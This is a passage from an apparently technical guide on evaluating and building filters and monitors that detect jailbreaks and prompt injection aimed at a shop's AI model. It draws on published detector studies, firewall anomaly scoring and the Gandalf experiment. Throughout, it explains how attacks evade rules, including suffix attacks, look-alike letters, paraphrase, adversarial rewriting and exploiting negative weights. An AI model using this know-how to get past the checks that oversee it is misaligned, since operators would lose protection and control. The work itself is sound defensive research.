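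*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) recommends two other measures: the false positive rate a threshold actually produces on messages from real users, and the share of each attack family that the detector catches at a strict false positive target, preferably 1%. The paper applies both to four detectors that read a chat model's internal calculations (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a simple trained classifier) and, for comparison, to a detector based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a text's wording is to a language model. The test covered four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 12 families of published jailbreaks.

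Tehabsim and colleagues first set each threshold so that about 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, would exceed it. MTK then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the legitimate messages in ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages, depending on the model. On a second collection of real messages, the rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. With so few prompts, chance alone could push a rate to about 9%, but most of the results were higher than that. MTK produced fewer false positives when they calibrated it on equally small samples of real messages, so the main problem was the kind of prompt, not the number.

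Setting the thresholds on real messages brought the false positives close to the target but also showed how uneven detection was. The table gives MTK's results, including for SAA, a family of attacks that add a suffix of odd characters to a request.

| Model | AUROC on SAA | SAA caught at 5% target | Average caught, all families, 5% target | Average caught, all families, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
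| Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 0.981 | 100% | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 0.850 | 2.6% | 55.4% | 36.9% |

A detector with an AUROC of 0.918 can catch almost no attacks at a low false positive rate. Suppose every attack in a family scores higher than 93% of legitimate requests and lower than the other 7%. The AUROC is then 0.93, but a threshold that flags the top 5% of legitimate requests catches no attacks. Llama-2's results are close to this example. As its false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100%.

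All 500 SAA prompts contained the same underlying request, so the tests were not independent and the results could have depended on that request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 SAA prompts with different requests, and MTK's detection rates hardly changed.

They also changed the examples that MTK compares each prompt with. On Llama-3, replacing 200 of the 1,600 examples with SAA-like ones raised detection of SAA from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered both, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Reporting only the SAA results would have made the change on Llama-3 look like a complete success.

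The attackers in this study never adapted to the detectors, so the detection rates probably overstate how well the detectors would work against determined attackers. Two of the detectors were partly Tehabsim and colleagues' own adaptations, so the study is a poor basis for choosing between products. Neither limitation affects the case for reporting each family separately.

### Rules against test cases

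The shop can look for similar gaps in its own filter by listing which rules match each test case. In this invented example, each row is a rule vector, a list that records 1 for each rule a request matched and 0 for each rule it didn't.

| Test case | "Heron" | Look-alikes of "Heron" | "launch date" | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: the Heron launch date | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack: when Heron arrives | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
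| Attack: "Heron" with a Cyrillic letter | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack: the new lamp's launch date | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Attack: when the new lamp goes on sale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack: the same question in Finnish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Legitimate: a plastic heron | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Legitimate: the kettle's launch date | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The look-alike rule matches everything that the plain "Heron" rule matches, so the plain rule is redundant. The "launch date" rule catches the same two attacks as the classifier and adds a false positive. On these eight cases, the shop could drop both rules without catching fewer attacks, but eight cases are too few to justify dropping them. The "launch date" rule may catch an attack that nobody has written down, and a plain word match is easier to explain in a log.

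Every rule missed the attacks in the two rows that contain only zeros, and adjusting the rules for "Heron" or "launch date" won't fix this. Rules can share such gaps even when each has a high detection rate. Two rules that each miss 20% of attacks will together miss 4% if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss the same attacks.

At the 1% target, none of Tehabsim and colleagues' four internal detectors caught more than 9.8% of SAA prompts on any model. A perplexity check caught all of them on three models and 25.2% on Vicuna, although it did poorly on attacks written in fluent language. A filter with two internal detectors would therefore gain more against SAA from a perplexity check than from a third internal detector. But each added check can add false positives, because a filter that blocks whenever any check matches also blocks every prompt that any check wrongly flags.

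### What a report has to state

The shop's result could appear in a report like this:

> This test used filter version 14 and main model version 3, with the settings attached. The attacker saw only what customers see and had not read the rules. Each attack session used one account and at most 100 attempts. The assistant revealed the launch date in 4 of 20 attack sessions (20%; 95% interval 8% to 42%), not counting two that timed out. A program searched the replies for the date, and a person confirmed all four leaks and read 200 replies marked as failed attacks. The filter blocked nothing in 480 of 500 ordinary sessions based on past support chats (96%; 94% to 97%), and it blocked 15 of 60 borderline requests (25%; 16% to 37%).

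The version matters because one new rule can change every figure. The level of access and the number of attempts show which attacker the 20% applies to.

The labelling has to separate bypasses from misses. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors for hidden instructions, checks whether a model follows the missed instruction. As a negative control, it runs the same documents without the instruction and subtracts the cases in which the model shows the behaviour anyway. Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 replies that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, and only three met a stricter standard of practical harm.

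If a model does the judging, the report should give its error rates separately for each system. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both really fail half the time. A judge that is right on 80% of the replies from each can still report 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes. Their formula for the expected reported rate, solved for the true rate α, gives a correction:

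α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

When bypasses are rare, a small error in the false positive rate (FPR) can change the corrected bypass rate substantially. With a reported rate of 5.85% and a true positive rate of 90%, the corrected rate is 1% if the FPR is 5%, 2.2% if it is 4%, and negative if it is 6%.

Technical failures need their own line in the results, because a time-out in the test equipment is neither a block nor a bypass. *PACE* removes a result from its main table if more than 5% of the runs failed for technical reasons, and lists the causes elsewhere.

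The report must also give the source of the legitimate requests, because MTK's false positives more than doubled on every model when real messages replaced curated prompts. Each interval should come with the raw count and the unit counted (attempts, sessions or families). Some results rest on too few cases even for an interval. *Confidently Wrong*, for example, gives no figure for the severity of a detector's misses when there are fewer than ten.

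## Scoring combinations of rule matches in one request

A rule that matches every question about a date would catch many attempts to find out when Heron goes on sale. It would also catch customers who want to know when their parcel will arrive, so the shop can't let the rule block requests by itself. It can still count the rule toward an anomaly score, a measure of how suspicious a request is. Each weak rule that matches raises the score, and the filter blocks the request only when the total is high enough.

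### How the Core Rule Set adds up points

Many web application firewalls, which inspect requests before a website processes them, already work this way. They use the Core Rule Set (CRS), a free collection of detection rules from the software-security foundation OWASP. OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* describes the procedure:

1. The firewall runs all its rules for requests. A rule that matches adds points to a running total and usually writes a log entry, but it doesn't block anything.
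2. The firewall compares the total with a threshold, which is 5 by default, and blocks the request if the total is at least that high.
3. If the request gets through, the website handles it and prepares a response.
4. The firewall runs its rules for responses, keeps a separate total, and withholds the response if that total reaches 4.

By the last step the website has already carried out the request, so withholding the response doesn't undo a deletion.

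The number of points depends on the severity the author assigned to the rule. The typical matches below come from Varnish Software's documentation.

| Severity | Points | Typical match |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 5 | An attack on the application |
| Error | 4 | A leak in the website's response |
| Warning | 3 | A client that appears malicious |
| Notice | 2 | A violation of the web's technical protocol |

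At the default threshold of 5, one critical match is enough to block a request. A warning and a notice also add up to 5, but two notices add up to only 4. Since most of the attacks CRS detects score 5 on a single rule, the default settings work much like a deny list, and adding up points matters mainly for lower-severity rules.

An operator can reduce false positives by raising the threshold, but OWASP CRS advises doing this only temporarily. A request's total score depends partly on how many rules cover the type of attack. More than 50 CRS rules cover SQL injection, so a real SQL injection attack easily scores 15 or 20. A rare attack that only one rule covers scores 5, so a threshold of 10 always lets it through.

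Cloudflare, which runs firewalls for other companies' websites, offers thresholds of 25, 40 and 60, with 40 as the default. A request needs eight critical matches to reach 40. OWASP CRS calls such high defaults "not a proper implementation" and says they will let attacks through. Cloudflare presumably puts more weight on avoiding false positives because it can't adjust the rules by hand for every customer. It warns in its documentation that file uploads may trigger the firewall even at a threshold of 25.

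CRS can also block a request after reading only its headers, the technical information at the start of the request. This saves computation, but the rules for the rest of the request then never run, so their matches are missing from the log. The shop would have the same problem if its filter stopped at the first match. It should run all the rules that need little compute on every request. For the rules that need more, it should record "not run" separately from "no match", so that a zero in the rule vector always means the rule ran and didn't match.

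### Four levels of strictness

CRS divides its rules into four "paranoia levels", each of which includes all the rules of the levels below it. The recommended uses come from OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels*, and the numbers of SQL injection rules come from *ModSec-Learn* (Scano, Floris and colleagues, 2024), which used CRS version 4.0.0.

| Level | SQL injection rules | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
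| 1 | 20 | Any public website |
| 2 | 51 | Sites with real user data, such as an online shop |
| 3 | 58 | Security at the level of online banking |
| 4 | 60 | The most valuable systems |

Level 1 should hardly ever produce a false positive. Level 4 detects almost every attack, according to OWASP CRS, but it also flags a lot of legitimate traffic, and an operator may need weeks to write exceptions for it.

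The paranoia level determines which rules run, and the threshold sets the score at which a request is blocked. Raising the threshold to compensate for turning on more rules can let through an attack that only one rule covers, because that attack can't score more than 5. OWASP CRS recommends keeping the threshold at 5 and choosing the level to suit the site.

An operator can try out a stricter level in shadow mode. The firewall runs the additional rules and logs their matches, but only points from the current level count towards blocking. As of version 4, the firewall keeps a separate score for each level (OWASP CRS, 2026). By default, it also logs every request that scores any points, so the operator can see which ones came close to the threshold. Version 4 also moved many specialised rules to higher levels, so a site that stays at level 1 after the upgrade will have fewer false positives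 but may lose some detections.

The shop could organise its rules the same way, with the name "Heron" at the lowest level and questions about dates at a stricter one.

### What a match is worth as evidence

A rule's severity measures how much damage an attack could do, not how likely a matching request is to be an attack. To estimate that likelihood, the shop has to know how often each rule matches attacks and how often it matches legitimate requests.

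Suppose an input filter has three weak rules. One matches any mention of the assistant's instructions, another matches words with odd letters, such as look-alikes from another alphabet, and the third matches questions about dates.

| Rule | Matches among attacks | Matches among legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 40% | 1% |
| Odd letters | 30% | 0.5% |
| Date | 50% | 4% |

The likelihood ratio of a rule vector says how many times more common that vector is among attacks than among legitimate requests. If the rules match independently of each other within each group, it is a product:

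likelihood ratio = Π pᵢ/qᵢ (rules that match) × Π (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − qᵢ) (rules that don't)

Here pᵢ is the share of attacks that rule i matches and qᵢ the share of legitimate requests. For a request with odd letters and a question about a date, but no mention of instructions, this gives

(0.30/0.005) × (0.50/0.04) × (0.60/0.99) = 60 × 12.5 × 0.606 ≈ 455

At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the odds before looking at the rules are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying them by 455 gives odds of about 0.045, or a probability of 4%. The request is hundreds of times more likely than average to be malicious, but it is still very likely innocent.

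The table below shows all eight combinations for a million requests, 100 of them attacks.

| Rules that match | Attacks | Legitimate requests | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 6 | 2 | 30,000 | 75% |
| Instructions and odd letters | 6 | 48 | 1,250 | 11% |
| Odd letters and date | 9 | 198 | 455 | 4% |
| Instructions and date | 14 | 398 | 352 | 3% |
| Odd letters only | 9 | 4,752 | 19 | 0.2% |
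| Instructions only | 14 | 9,551 | 15 | 0.1% |
| Date only | 21 | 39,398 | 5 | 0.05% |
| None | 21 | 945,553 | 0.2 | 0.002% |

Flagging every request with odd letters would catch 30 attacks and about 5,000 legitimate requests, while flagging requests that match at least two rules catches 35 attacks and only 646 legitimate requests. Rules that are too noisy to use alone can therefore be useful together. The shop might block only requests that match all three rules and send those that match two to a slower, more accurate classifier.

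Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, as in CRS scoring. In base 2, the odd letters add 5.9 points, the date adds 3.6, and the lack of a match for instructions subtracts 0.7, for a total of 8.8. At this base rate, a request needs 13.3 points to have an even chance of being an attack. Adding points is therefore sound if they measure evidence, but CRS points measure severity.

The percentages can be wrong if the samples behind them are unrepresentative. The 30% for odd letters probably comes from the shop's own tests, and a tester who favored look-alike letters would have raised it. If a rule never matches a legitimate request, dividing by its zero match rate makes its evidence look infinite. For a rule that matched none of 1,000 legitimate requests, the shop should replace zero with the 95% upper bound on the match rate, about 0.3%.

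### Learning the weights

The shop could also let a program work out the points from examples. Scano and colleagues did this for the SQL injection rules in CRS. They ran the rules on each request, recorded the matches as a rule vector, and trained several models on the vectors. In a linear model, the score is

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

where xᵢ is 1 if rule i matched, wᵢ is the weight the model has learned for that rule, and b is a constant. The model flags the request if the score is at least zero. It learns all the weights together, so two rules that always match the same requests share the credit between them. The likelihood-ratio method would count them twice.

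The data consisted of 25,000 attacks, many of them from an automated attack tool, and 25,000 legitimate requests from real websites. Scano and colleagues trained on four-fifths of the data and tested on the rest. They set each model's threshold to flag 1% of the legitimate requests, then measured what share of the attacks it caught. With CRS's default points, detection was 92.5% at level 1 but only 68.6% at level 4. The additional rules at level 4 made the firewall worse because they gave legitimate requests more points, so the threshold had to rise to keep false positives at 1%.

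With learned weights, detection at level 4 was at least 99%. The extra rules no longer did harm, since the models could give the noisy ones little weight. One model gave 18 rules a weight of zero. Some rules received negative weights, so a match made a request look more innocent. At level 1, learning made no difference, so the improvement needed both the additional rules and the new weights.

The test was probably somewhat easy because Scano and colleagues split the requests at random. Attack tools tend to produce many similar attacks, so the training set likely contained close variants of the test cases.

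### How escaping one rule can trigger another

An attacker can try to rewrite an attack until no important rule matches. *ModSec-AdvLearn* tested learned weights against such an attacker (Montaruli, Floris and colleagues, 2023; final version in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security*, 2025). The attacker was WAF-A-MoLE, a program that randomly rewrites a database command without changing what it does, for example by inserting comments or writing a number in another form. After each round it keeps the changes that lowered the filter's score, and it can send up to 2,000 queries per attack.

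Adversarial training also uses WAF-A-MoLE, which rewrites some of the training attacks to get past the current model. Montaruli and colleagues then add the rewritten versions to the training set, labelled as attacks, and retrain the model.

They also tried a method that takes less work and needs no rewritten attacks. It assumes that an attacker can switch up to λ rule matches on or off at will. In a linear model, this can change the score by at most λ times the largest weight, so the training keeps that weight small. For example, if three rules have weights of 6, 1 and 1 and the threshold is 5, a request that matches all three scores 8, but escaping the heavy rule lowers the score to 2. If the weights are 3, 3 and 2, the request also scores 8, but escaping any one rule still leaves a score of at least 5.

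The study used two datasets. In one, a program generated the legitimate database commands from a simple grammar. The other, Scano and colleagues' collection, contains real web traffic. The table shows the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate, before and after WAF-A-MoLE rewrote them. The CRS figures are for its best level in each column, and the learned models use all the rules.

| Weights | Generated data: original | Generated data: rewritten | Real traffic: original | Real traffic: rewritten |
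|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRS points | 66.8% | 45.9% | 92.8% | 59.5% |
| Learned, linear | 86.8% | 64.0% | 99.4% | 69.9% |
| Learned, with small weights | 82.6% | 58.7% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| Linear, with adversarial training | 85.3% | 82.6% | 99.3% | 93.5% |
| Random forest, with adversarial training | 87.2% | 84.9% | 99.7% | 95.1% |

(A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, so it can take account of which rules match together.)

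Adversarial training improved detection of rewritten attacks on both datasets and barely reduced the linear model's detection of the original ones. Keeping the weights small worked very well on real traffic but failed on the generated data, so it is hard to recommend without testing it on one's own requests. Montaruli and colleagues report improvements of 30% in detection and 85% in robustness, but these are relative figures. In percentage points, the largest gains on the generated data are 20 for original attacks and 39 for rewritten ones.

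The most useful result for other filters is the explanation. For each rule, Montaruli and colleagues calculated

Δaᵢ = aᵢ − aᵢ′

where aᵢ is the share of original attacks that the rule matches and aᵢ′ the share of rewritten ones. More than a third of the rules had a positive value, so the rewriting helped attacks escape them. The rewriting did not affect other rules, and some matched only after it. An attacker who breaks up a suspicious phrase with a comment, for instance, may escape the rule for the phrase and trigger a rule that looks for comments.

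The ordinary linear model put most of its positive weight on rules the attacker could escape. Adversarial training moved weight to the unaffected rules and to those the rewriting triggered. WAF-A-MoLE still succeeded sometimes, partly because the retrained model gave a few escapable rules negative weights.

The shop can apply this finding by computing Δaᵢ from its invariance tests, comparing the rule vectors of the blocked requests with those of their variants. For example, if a customer swaps a letter in "Heron" for a Cyrillic one, the rule for the name no longer matches, but the rule for odd letters does. Few innocent customers have a reason to write the name that way. Rules that start to match only after a change deserve more weight than their severity suggests.

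Attackers can exploit negative weights. Suppose the shop's model learns that people who mention a pond are nearly always innocent and subtracts points for the word. An attacker can then add a pond to any question about Heron. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a filter with a similar weakness. The filter's 93 patterns help produce a risk score from 0 to 100, but it ignores weak signals if the text contains words like "debug", "fix" or "explain". This reduces false positives among programmers, but attackers can use those words too. Setting negative weights to zero is safer, though it produces a few more false positives.

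### Scoring rarity without labelled attacks

Learning weights requires examples of attacks, and a shop that has just launched its assistant may have none. It can still score how rare a rule vector is in its ordinary traffic:

rarity = −log₂ P(rule vector)

If the rules are independent, each match adds −log₂ qᵢ to the request's score and each non-match adds −log₂(1 − qᵢ). A request that matches none of the three Heron rules scores 0.1, one with odd letters and a date scores 12.3, and one that matches all three scores 18.9. This order is sensible here because matches on all three rules are more common among attacks.

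A rare request isn't necessarily hostile. Suppose a rule matches requests in Finnish, which make up 0.1% of both attacks and legitimate requests. A match has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence either way, but it adds 10 points of rarity. The shop should leave such rules out of the score or compare Finnish requests only with each other.

Counting whole combinations avoids assuming that rules match independently, but it works only for a handful of rules. Three rules have eight possible vectors, while 62 rules have more than 10¹⁸, nearly all of which will never occur in the log. Attacks already in the log are also a problem because they raise the counts of the combinations they match. In the shop's table, six of the eight requests that match all three rules are attacks, and an attacker who sent thousands more would make that combination look normal.

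Gilliéron (2021), in *A new attempt to combine the CRS with machine learning*, tried a model of normal traffic on a real website. The site's owners were getting about 90 false alerts a day from CRS and didn't dare let it block anything. She trained an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and treats a request as unusual if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest. The forest used 26 features as input rather than a rule vector. These included the hour, the length of the request and its share of capitals, digits and special characters.

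The model received only requests that CRS had already flagged, and the firewall would block a request only if the model also classified it as an attack. The model missed about a third of the attacks in the test. Switching off one CRS rule removed 95% of the false alerts without missing any more attacks in the test set, and the model could not identify the remaining 5% as false either. Gilliéron concluded that such models would be more useful for finding attacks that CRS misses, which her setup couldn't do. She trained the model only on normal traffic, but still had to sort two weeks of alerts by hand to identify it.

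*Machine learning-assisted virtual patching* (2018) had reported better results for a similar idea. It combined CRS's firewall with a model of valid requests for sites with no data of their own yet, and with a more accurate model for sites that had data. The two studies measured different things on different traffic, so neither establishes how well rarity works. Gilliéron's comparison with adjusting one rule is the more useful test for an operator, because adjusting a rule takes less effort.

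### Rules that match the same requests

The likelihood ratio of 455 is based on the assumption that odd letters and questions about dates occur independently among legitimate requests. Suppose instead that most odd letters come from order confirmations, which customers paste into the chat when they ask about a delivery. If 40% of legitimate requests with odd letters include a question about a date, rather than 4%, the combination is ten times as common among legitimate requests. The likelihood ratio then drops to about 45, and the probability of an attack drops to less than 0.5%. The shop can check for this by counting how often each pair of rules matches together in its ordinary traffic and comparing that rate with the product of the two rules' individual match rates.

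Measurements on AI filters suggest that such overlap is common. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested seven jailbreak defences on harmless prompts. At least one defence refused 60% of the prompts, compared with the 81% expected if the defences had refused independently, because they tended to refuse the same prompts. A second match on an innocent request is therefore less surprising than the multiplication implies.

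Filters also overlap in what they miss. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested agent filters on 560 actions they should have blocked.

| Pair of filters | Missed by each | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The fixed rules and the language model made almost unrelated mistakes, but the two language models often missed the same actions. Adding rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three language models had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions by itself, yet it caught a few that those groups had missed. So a rule's own detection rate is a poor guide to what it adds to a score.

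Yang did not test against an attacker who adapts. The rules also missed 52.9% of a set of actions from outside the project. Rules and language models are nearly independent, but they may not stay so once an attacker studies both.

### Unusual but innocent customers

Writing in an unusual way can raise a request's score. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested detectors on harmless requests inside the kind of wrapping that jailbreaks use, and every specialised jailbreak detector wrongly flagged more than 25% of them on average. The most extreme one caught 95.3% of attacks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. These detectors respond to the form of an attack, which customers can also use in harmless requests.

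A score can act like a deny list if a single match is enough to pass the threshold, as in Onitiju and Vakilinia's system for prompts. The system calculates a weighted sum of features for each kind of attack, with weights chosen by a search over a validation set. For disguised text, the sum has only one feature, the share of three disguises that the prompt contains. One of the three is any word of three or more capital letters, so a question about a "USB" cable scores 1/3. That is above the published threshold of 0.30, so the system should flag the question. The reported false positive rate for technical documents is only 3%, so the system they ran may differ from the published formula. It flagged 12% of the harmless role-playing prompts, but there were only 50 of them.

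The shop should calculate the false positive rate separately for customers who write in other languages, paste in long texts or use accessibility software, because an average over all customers will hide high rates in these groups.

### Requests that match nothing

In the shop's example, 21 of the 100 attacks match no rule. The likelihood ratio for such a request is 0.2, so matching no rule counts as evidence that the request is legitimate. Changing the rule weights doesn't help, because a request that matches no rule has no weights to add.

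Other features can help with some of these attacks. *Adaptive Dual-Layer Web Application Firewall (ADL-WAF)* (2025) measures the proportions of alphanumeric characters, special characters and suspicious words in a web request. The shop could add a message's length, its language and the number of characters that canonicalisation changed. A long coded text would stand out on several of these features even if it contained no listed word.

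Such features can work much better on some attacks than on others. For perplexity, *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) reports AUROCs from 0.43, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.96 across several hand-written attacks on one chat model. "Is anything new coming in spring?" would pass all these checks, since its length, letters and wording are normal.

### Why results on database queries may not carry over

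The results of *ModSec-AdvLearn* depend on features of SQL that ordinary language lacks. An attack on a database has to remain a valid command, so the attacker has a limited number of ways to rewrite it. WAF-A-MoLE uses seven kinds of change, most of which add something peculiar that a rule can detect, such as a comment in the middle of a command or a condition that is always true. The same seven kinds appeared in both training and testing, so even for SQL the study doesn't show what would happen with a kind that was absent from training.

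David C warns against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, and a customer can ask about Heron in any number of plain sentences. Disguising the name with odd letters leaves a trace, much as inserting a comment does in an SQL injection attack, but using different words does not. Learned weights should therefore help the shop against disguised requests but do little against paraphrases.

Legitimate requests are also harder to tell apart from attacks in prose. Few people type SQL fragments into a web form by accident, but the shop's customers often ask about dates, lamps and instructions. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) notes that early prompt filters nevertheless adopted the same combination of patterns, severity labels and totals.

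The closest test on prompts is *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026), which combined strong language-model classifiers with a score for structural signs of an attack, such as text that imitates the developer's instructions or tries to give the model a new role. Adding the score brought small gains in some settings, including at low false positive rates on harder data. No detector was best everywhere, and a simple model based on word counts did surprisingly well on one set of difficult harmless prompts. The shop should expect similarly small gains from scoring its own rules, and should measure them on its own customers' messages before it lets the score block anyone.

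## Detecting attackers from rule matches over time

A competitor who asks an innocent-sounding question such as "Is anything new coming in spring?" has probably tried several blunter ones first, and the filter will have blocked some of them. David C says failed tool calls may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack, and the same applies to blocked questions. He advises owners to work out in advance what an attacker might want from the system and what normal use looks like, and then to log enough to spot suspicious activity. This may mean logging the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls.

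David C gives no measurements, but Pfister and colleagues' password game, Gandalf, provides some. Against an ordinary chatbot with a short instruction to keep the password secret, successful players needed four to seven attempts on average, depending on the model. Against several defences combined, they needed an average of 42 with one model and 87 with another, and nobody succeeded with the third. Monitoring therefore has many attempts in which to detect an attacker when the filter is strong, but a weak filter may fail after only a few.

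### What failed attempts look like

The filter's log can show an attack in progress in several ways, but each pattern also has innocent explanations.

| Pattern in the log | What an attacker may be doing | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Several rule matches in one session | Trying one approach after another | The customer's topic resembles a forbidden one |
| Near-identical rewordings | Looking for a wording that passes | A customer tries to make a refused question clearer |
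| A block, then a similar request that passes | Using a gap just found | The pond owner asks for a "plastic bird" instead |
| A sudden fall in a rule's match rate | Using a way around the rule that has become widely known | A software update broke the rule, or customers lost interest |
| The same wording from many accounts | Spreading attempts over accounts | A newsletter suggested a question to its readers |

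A blocked request followed by a similar one that passes is the most urgent of these, because the second request may be a bypass. The monitor can find such pairs by comparing the requests' embeddings, and someone can then read the assistant's reply to the second request. If the reply mentions the lamp, the shop has found a bypass without guessing the customer's intentions.

A fall in a rule's match rate is easy to overlook because it looks like good news. If the "Heron" rule matches 40 requests a day and then none, the shop should send a test request containing the name before concluding that people have stopped asking.

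### The Gandalf experiment

The simplest way to act on failed attempts is to stop a session after a set number of flagged requests, called the block threshold. Pfister and colleagues tested this with data from a special version of Gandalf, which ran from 1 October to 7 November 2024 and collected 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions. Players had to enter the password to reach the next level, so the game recorded which sessions succeeded.

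The game assigned each player at random to one of three OpenAI models and one of three tasks: open-ended chat, summarising texts, or talking only about wizards. After a level with no defence and one with a short instruction, players met three stronger defences in random order:

- a substring check, which is a kind of deny rule and blocked messages or replies containing strings such as "password";
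- a second call to the same model, which judged whether the user was behaving maliciously;
- longer and stricter instructions.

The final level combined all three. The random order matters because players improve with practice. If the substring check had always come third, players would have had more practice when they attacked it than when they attacked the other two.

Pfister and colleagues then checked whether the three defences catch the same attacks. They took the last prompt from each session on those levels, removed duplicates, and resubmitted each prompt to all three. They left out the summarising task, where refusals are hard to recognise, and any prompt that the short instruction alone could stop. Only 14.5% of the remaining attacks were blocked by all three defences, though a table in the appendix implies 10%. According to the same table, 84% were blocked by at least one.

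To test the block threshold, they selected sessions in which the player found the password with a final prompt that none of the defences blocked. They ran every prompt from these sessions through the defences and counted the flagged ones. With the combined defence, a block threshold of 3 flagged prompts would have stopped 75% of these attacks before the final prompt.

This result probably overstates how well the threshold would work against someone who knows about it. Gandalf's players faced no penalty for a refusal, so they had no reason to avoid obvious attempts or to start a new session after two blocks. The experiment replayed old prompts, so it couldn't show how players would have responded to the threshold. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) also warns that prompts from attack games are written to solve puzzles and may not resemble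 real attacks. The paper discusses two other games, but the warning plausibly applies to Gandalf.

### What a block threshold costs legitimate customers

Everyone who plays Gandalf is attacking it, so Pfister and colleagues had to construct their legitimate sessions. They used 1,000 ordinary prompts from a public collection and 60 borderline ones they wrote themselves, such as questions about ciphers and about keeping passwords safe. They measured how often each defence wrongly flagged these prompts. They then assumed that legitimate sessions are as long as attacking ones and that every request in a session has the same independent chance of being flagged. With a false positive rate of p and a block threshold of T, a session of L requests avoids being stopped with probability

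Σ C(L, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴸ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to T − 1

where C(L, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of L. The table applies this formula to sessions of ten requests with a threshold of 3, using the published false positive rates for the combined defence.

| Model | Ordinary requests flagged | Ordinary sessions not stopped | Borderline requests flagged | Borderline sessions not stopped |
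|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 11.0% | 91% | 42.0% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.2% | 99.9% | 32.2% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 1.9% | 99.9% | 26.3% | 49% |

Hardly anyone asks ten trick questions in a row, so the last column is close to a worst case. The figures for ordinary sessions are too optimistic, because false positives cluster in sessions like the pond owner's. If the 2.2% of requests flagged with GPT-4o-mini all came from 2.2% of customers, the system would stop about 2.2% of sessions, roughly 20 times as many as in the table.

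The substring check caused many of these errors. With GPT-4o-mini, it wrongly flagged 23.7% of the borderline prompts, while the check that used a second call to the model wrongly flagged 1.7%. Pfister and colleagues caution against using their results to rank types of defence, since they put more work into some than others. Still, a company that blocks sessions after a set number of matches on a crude word rule will block many innocent ones, even if the rule is useful for blocking single requests.

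To choose a threshold, they calculate

V = (1 − λ) × attacker failure rate + λ × session completion rate

and pick the threshold with the highest V. The weight λ runs from 0, where only security matters, to 1, where only legitimate users do. At λ = 0.4, the best threshold for borderline sessions with the combined defence was 2. The data can't supply λ, so the shop has to decide how many lost customers a leaked launch date is worth.

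When a session reaches the threshold, the system can check it more strictly instead of ending it. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026), an alarm sends every later prompt in the stream to a stricter check, while the ordinary filter continues as before. The stricter check stays on even after the suspicious prompts fall outside the period the monitor covers. In the shop, the pond owner would still get his answers, but a little more slowly. The shop should also decide when the stricter checks end, so that one alarm doesn't slow a customer's service indefinitely.

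### A baseline for accounts

An attacker can avoid a session threshold by coming back the next day, so the monitor should also count matches for each account. Suppose a retailer has a million active accounts that average 0.2 rule matches each per day, nearly all false positives. The retailer wants an alarm when an account has five or more matches in a day.

The usual first attempt at a baseline is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that matches occur independently and at the same rate for every account. The probability of n matches is then

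P(n) = e⁻ᵐ mⁿ / n!

where m is the mean. With m = 0.2, five or more matches should occur in about two accounts per million, so the alarm seems to be very safe.

But most customers never trigger a rule, while a few who sell garden ornaments trigger one throughout the day. The negative binomial distribution allows for this by giving each account its own rate. Its variance is m + m²/k, where m is the mean and k is the dispersion parameter. A smaller k means that accounts differ more. With m = 0.2 and k = 0.1, the variance is 0.6, three times the Poisson value.

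| Matches in one day | Accounts per million, Poisson | Accounts per million, negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 818,700 | 896,000 |
| 1 | 163,700 | 59,700 |
| 2 to 4 | 17,500 | 37,400 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 6,900 |

The average number of matches is the same in both columns, but the second has about 3,000 times as many false alarms. Reading them at a minute each would take 115 hours a day. To get back to two false alarms per million, the retailer would have to raise the threshold from 5 to 22, and an attacker could then trigger 21 matches a day without setting off an alarm.

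The values of 0.2 and 0.1 are invented, and the retailer should estimate its own from several weeks of logs. Comparing each account with its own past works better than using a single high threshold. An account that goes from no matches a day to six then stands out, while a seller of garden ornaments who has always had ten does not. New accounts, which attackers may well use, have no past, so the retailer should compare them with other new accounts. It also helps to count how many different rules an account triggers instead of its total matches, because the seller triggers the same rule repeatedly while someone probing the filter tends to trigger several.

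### Alarms for slow change

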